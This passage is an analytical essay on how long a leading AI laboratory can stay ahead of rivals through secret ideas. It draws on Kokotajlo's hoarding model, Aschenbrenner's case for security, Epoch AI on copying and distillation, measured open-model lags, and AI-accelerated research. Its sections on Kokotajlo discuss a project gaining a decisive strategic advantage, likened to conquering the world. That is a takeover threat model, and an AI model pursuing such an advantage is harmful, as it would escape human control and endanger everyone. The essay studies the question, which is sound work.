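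The chance of duplication can also fall over time. Researchers who start from the same new result tend to finish at about the same time, so a discovery is most likely to be duplicated in the months after it is made, and less likely once the rivals who set out together have finished or given up. Hill and Stein's data offer slight support for this. Among races with full dates, 979 teams lost after uploading their structures and 1,778 lost in the earlier stage between collecting data and uploading. Scaling up the 2.9% in proportion gives about 5% for the earlier stage. That stage usually lasts one to two years, so the yearly chance is nearer 4% than 8%, although the figure omits teams that gave up. The chance also falls when fields drift apart, as they did during the First World War, and it is almost zero once nobody is working on the question.

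News of a success can suddenly change the chance that others will duplicate it, as the launch of OpenAI's o1 probably did. The duplication rate measured while an idea is secret is therefore a poor guide to how long rivals will take once a product or announcement shows that the idea works.

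## How long an AI laboratory can stay ahead on unpublished ideas

A leading AI company usually owes its position to several unpublished ideas, such as a way of filtering training data, a rule for rewarding good answers, or a setting that stops a long training run from failing. Rivals find some of these quickly and others slowly, while the leader adds more.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarding

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leading AI project does not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined to get far ahead. He was replying to the many people who expect AI to progress gradually and think no project will get far ahead, because none could invent that much.

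1. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one or keep it.
2. Every project can use all the published innovations, plus its own private ones.
3. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has the most to work with.
4. If having more innovations speeds up research, that project adds to its hoard faster than the others do.

Suppose everyone can use 1,000 published ideas, the leader has 50 private ones, and each of 20 rivals has 40. The rivals have 800 private ideas between them, but they don't share, so each can use only 1,040 ideas, while the leader can use 1,050.

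Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how long a lead an AI project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. He thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology, and that even if progress was gradual, there was at least a 30% chance that some AI project could gain such an advantage.

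He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought secrets escape much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found that in this argument he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that a follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year from all sources, it needs 0.3 years, or just under four months, to have as many as the leader has now. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs 0.03 years, or 11 days. Even if the leader then had 60 ideas that the follower lacked, it would be only 22 days ahead.

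He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of the projects' lead in time if each uses only its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

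Kokotajlo gave up the argument but kept at least part of the conclusion. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of such a period would probably get far enough ahead. It is also debatable whether a lead in ideas or a lead in time matters more. When two weapons or two products compete on the same day, the better one wins by as much as its extra ideas are worth, even if they amount to only a few days' lead. But a company needs a lead in time if it wants to build factories, or to test a dangerous model carefully before a rival releases one.

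The length of the lead depends heavily on how long ideas stay secret. If the leader withholds 15 new ideas a year and each stays secret for two years on average, its stock of secret ideas settles at 15 × 2 = 30. If research then speeds up tenfold, the leader withholds 150 a year. If secrets still last two years, the stock climbs towards 300, which gives the same 0.3-year lead as before the speedup, now against a follower gaining 1,000 ideas a year. The climb is slow, though, and after one year the stock is about 136 ideas, a lead of seven weeks. If secrets last only a tenth as long as before, the stock stays at 30, a lead of 11 days.

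Kokotajlo's expectation about spies supports the longer estimate of how long a secret lasts. But a laboratory also loses a secret when a rival rediscovers it, which should happen sooner if rivals' research has sped up too.

### Ten secrets at once

A hoard also takes longer to match than a single secret because the rival has to wait for the last idea it needs. Suppose it needs ten, looks for all of them at the same time, and would take a year on average to find any particular one. With ten searches under way, the first success comes after a tenth of a year on average. Nine searches remain, so the next takes a ninth of a year, and so on until the last, which takes a full year:

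1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.9 years

After one year the rival has about six of the ten secrets, but only a 1% chance of having them all. That chance is 23% after two years and 60% after three. Adding more secrets of the same kind makes little difference, since 20 of them would take 3.6 years on average. One much harder secret matters more, because if it takes five years on average, the whole set takes at least that long on average.

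These waits are shorter if the rival can do without some of the leader's ideas.

| What changes | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the rival must find all ten | 2.9 years |
| The rival learns five of them from a leak | 2.3 years |
| Each idea has a substitute that is just as easy to find | 1.5 years |
| Any eight of the ten are enough | 1.4 years |

A leak of five of the ten secrets saves the rival less than eight months, because it still has to wait for the slowest of the other five. Skipping the two slowest would cut the wait in half. A rival can skip an idea if it finds a substitute, and substitutes seem to be common in machine learning. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's k1.5 got similar scores, although the two companies scaled rewards and handled the length of answers differently. A company can also make up for a missing idea by buying more data or training for longer, if it has the money.

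### The case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories could build a very large lead on ideas alone. He estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year, and that this contributed roughly as much to progress as bigger computers did. He thought that within a few years the American laboratories' secrets could be worth as much as 10 or even 100 times the computing power. At a threefold gain per year, those advantages correspond to about two and four years of algorithmic progress.

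He thought outsiders had kept up until then because the basic recipe was public. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, and universities contributed little at the frontier. He also expected laboratories to run short of text to train on. Whoever found a way past this "data wall" would have an advantage that a rival could not match by buying more processors.

Aschenbrenner cited quantitative trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep such secrets. People had told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to give away a firm's whole advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough.

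Unlike a trading firm, an AI company sells its method's output to competitors, who can collect examples of it, so the comparison is imperfect. Limiting knowledge of the method to dozens of people would prevent some leaks, but it would not stop rivals from rediscovering the method when prompted by those examples.

Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets and that people talked about them at parties in San Francisco. Unless this changed rapidly, he expected key breakthroughs to reach China within 12 to 24 months. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he had expected. Short gaps since 2024 therefore don't refute him. The gaps could mean that the secrets leaked or that the secrets were never very hard to find.

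His estimate of their value also suggests how an advantage fades. Suppose ten secrets together are worth ten times the computing power, and each multiplies efficiency by the same amount, about 1.26. A rival that has found six of them needs only 2.5 times the leader's computing power to match it. If every idea helps on its own, the rival gets over half of the benefit in the first year, rather than having to wait 2.9 years for it.

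### Innovation, replication and distillation

Ideas also spread through gossip, job changes, papers and products. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI considered whether these routes let a company compete with one that has ten times its computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

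A method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both become twice as efficient, the richer company still has ten times the effective computing power of the poorer one.

#### Inventing faster

Epoch AI saw no reason to expect poorer companies to innovate faster, and thought the opposite more likely. Scarcity may push a poorer company towards risky ideas that save a lot of computation, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with several good ones, including GRPO. But laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas and check whether they still work in large models, where some bring their biggest gains. It can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

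#### Copying the idea

Followers can rebuild an innovation from limited public information. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first it revealed only an outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar but less accurate program, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. RoseTTAFold may have needed only half as much computation to train. Both teams published on the same day, so the academics made this prompted rediscovery without the details of DeepMind's design.

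Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, OpenAI had the method to itself after the launch for much less time than the release dates of competing products suggest.

Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during that time. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them everything they need. Richer companies also learn from others, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring from universities.

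#### Copying the model's answers

Distillation now commonly means training a model on text written by a stronger model. This can transfer abilities without revealing the ideas behind them, so a follower may match the leader's results and still not know how to produce the next improvement.

Distillation uses modest amounts of text. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, or about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of conducting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. But small models learn only part of what a large one can do. On the 2024 AIME, R1 solved 80% of the problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

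Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their makers had in mind, and a leader can withhold its best model from customers. A company that wants strong reasoning will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

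Taking the three routes together, Epoch AI concluded that poorer companies "probably can't fully make up" for a tenfold disadvantage, though it did not rule this out. Even if followers never catch up, the lead could still be short, because a company can remain only a few months behind for years.

### The measured gaps

The lag behind the leaders is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with less computing power than the leading American companies.

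Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

Several groups have made similar comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers skills useful for attacking computer systems, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a later estimate for the same field. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

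| Estimate | What the tests cover | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
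| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between open and closed models is larger on private questions, which suggests that some of the open models' scores come from preparation for well-known tests. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, finds closed models more robust than open ones with the same scores.

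The measured length of a lead can vary greatly with the choice of index. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using a different set of tests, treats the same model as the first from open developers to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released about 16 months earlier.

The measured lag also depends on the date used. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released its weights on 4 November, so the model was 53 days behind at launch, 64 days behind when people could download it and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until another open model comes out. It also covers only scores that open models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 368 points, and nobody knows how long an open model will take to match that.

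#### What the gaps are made of

None of these numbers measures an insight lead, as a rough calculation shows. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing power and algorithms each contribute about a threefold improvement a year, which would advance the frontier about tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with the same ideas and a tenth of the computing power should be a year behind. If it is only three months behind, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8, something else has made up most of the difference.

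A follower with a smaller budget could stay close to the leader by distilling the leader's models, or it could only appear close because the tests overstate its ability. The two companies' spending on training any one model may also be closer than their total budgets. Or the follower could have better ideas than the leader about saving computation, even though its models are less capable.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes it as a counterexample to the charge that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. Moonshot had attributed the success of its earlier K3 to original work on the model's architecture. K3.1 Pro is some evidence for that explanation, but Moonshot could have collected distillation data before the defences improved, and the defences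 may not work very well.

Closed laboratories have at least one other advantage that does not depend on secret ideas. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published on Interconnects, suggests that they could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A rival that knew how to do this might still lack the users to supply the feedback.

#### Models that nobody outside can test

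Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI's work on reasoning seems to have been under way for at least ten months before o1 appeared, and a comparison of released products would not have shown any of that work.

Companies have begun to publish a few of their internal measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which shows how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men were interested in agreeing on limits to the pace of development. These records could reveal a lead in pretraining, but not one like o1's, which came from reinforcement learning.

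### When AI does the research

Kokotajlo's tenfold speed-up was hypothetical in 2019. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

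Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

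Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. That belief is some evidence of an insight lead, although a cautious company might remove a good deal that competitors already know. Even a bare result could help a rival. If one learned that a certain kind of automation had doubled Anthropic's pace, it would know where to look, much as DeepSeek and Moonshot learned from o1's launch what was worth trying.

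News of this kind also arrives late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates were typically too high. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that ideas are very valuable. It does not show that they stay private, because algorithms can drive progress just as well when everybody knows them. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Epoch AI's finding that laboratories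 use most of their computing power for experiments.

#### Longer leads or faster rediscovery

Suppose the leader is three months ahead at the old pace of research, and one or both companies then speed up. The table gives the lead a year later, measured by how long the follower would need to get to where the leader is by then.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
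| 1 | 1 | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 15 months |

If the leader sells its best research model, a rival can use it too, and both companies speed up at about the same time, as in the second row. Each secret then also lasts half as long. In the earlier example, a rival that searched twice as fast would find all ten ideas in about a year and a half.

If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower speeds up only when its own models become good enough, three months after the leader's did. The lead stays at three months, but those three months contain twice as much progress as before.

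The last two rows describe a follower that cannot match the leader's pace even with an equally good model, because it has too few processors to run as many AI researchers or test as many of their ideas. Epoch AI called this a wildcard in its April analysis. It could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

Results are harder to check in automated AI research than in automated mathematics. Claude Fable could match five of Astra's results within a day because a model that rediscovers a proof can check it easily. To find out whether a rediscovered training method works, somebody has to pay for an experiment, sometimes a very large one. Faster thinking therefore helps a follower with little money less than it would in mathematics, and the secrets that last longest are likely to be those that are expensive to test.

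Faster research should mostly shorten leads, measured in time, between companies of similar size that can all automate their work. A company with ten times the computing power of its rivals is more likely to pull away, especially if it holds back its best models.

Open models were about three months behind the frontier in both October 2025 and December 2026, although the two estimates use different indices. If the frontier now advances 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as it used to, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a lag of four to six months did before.
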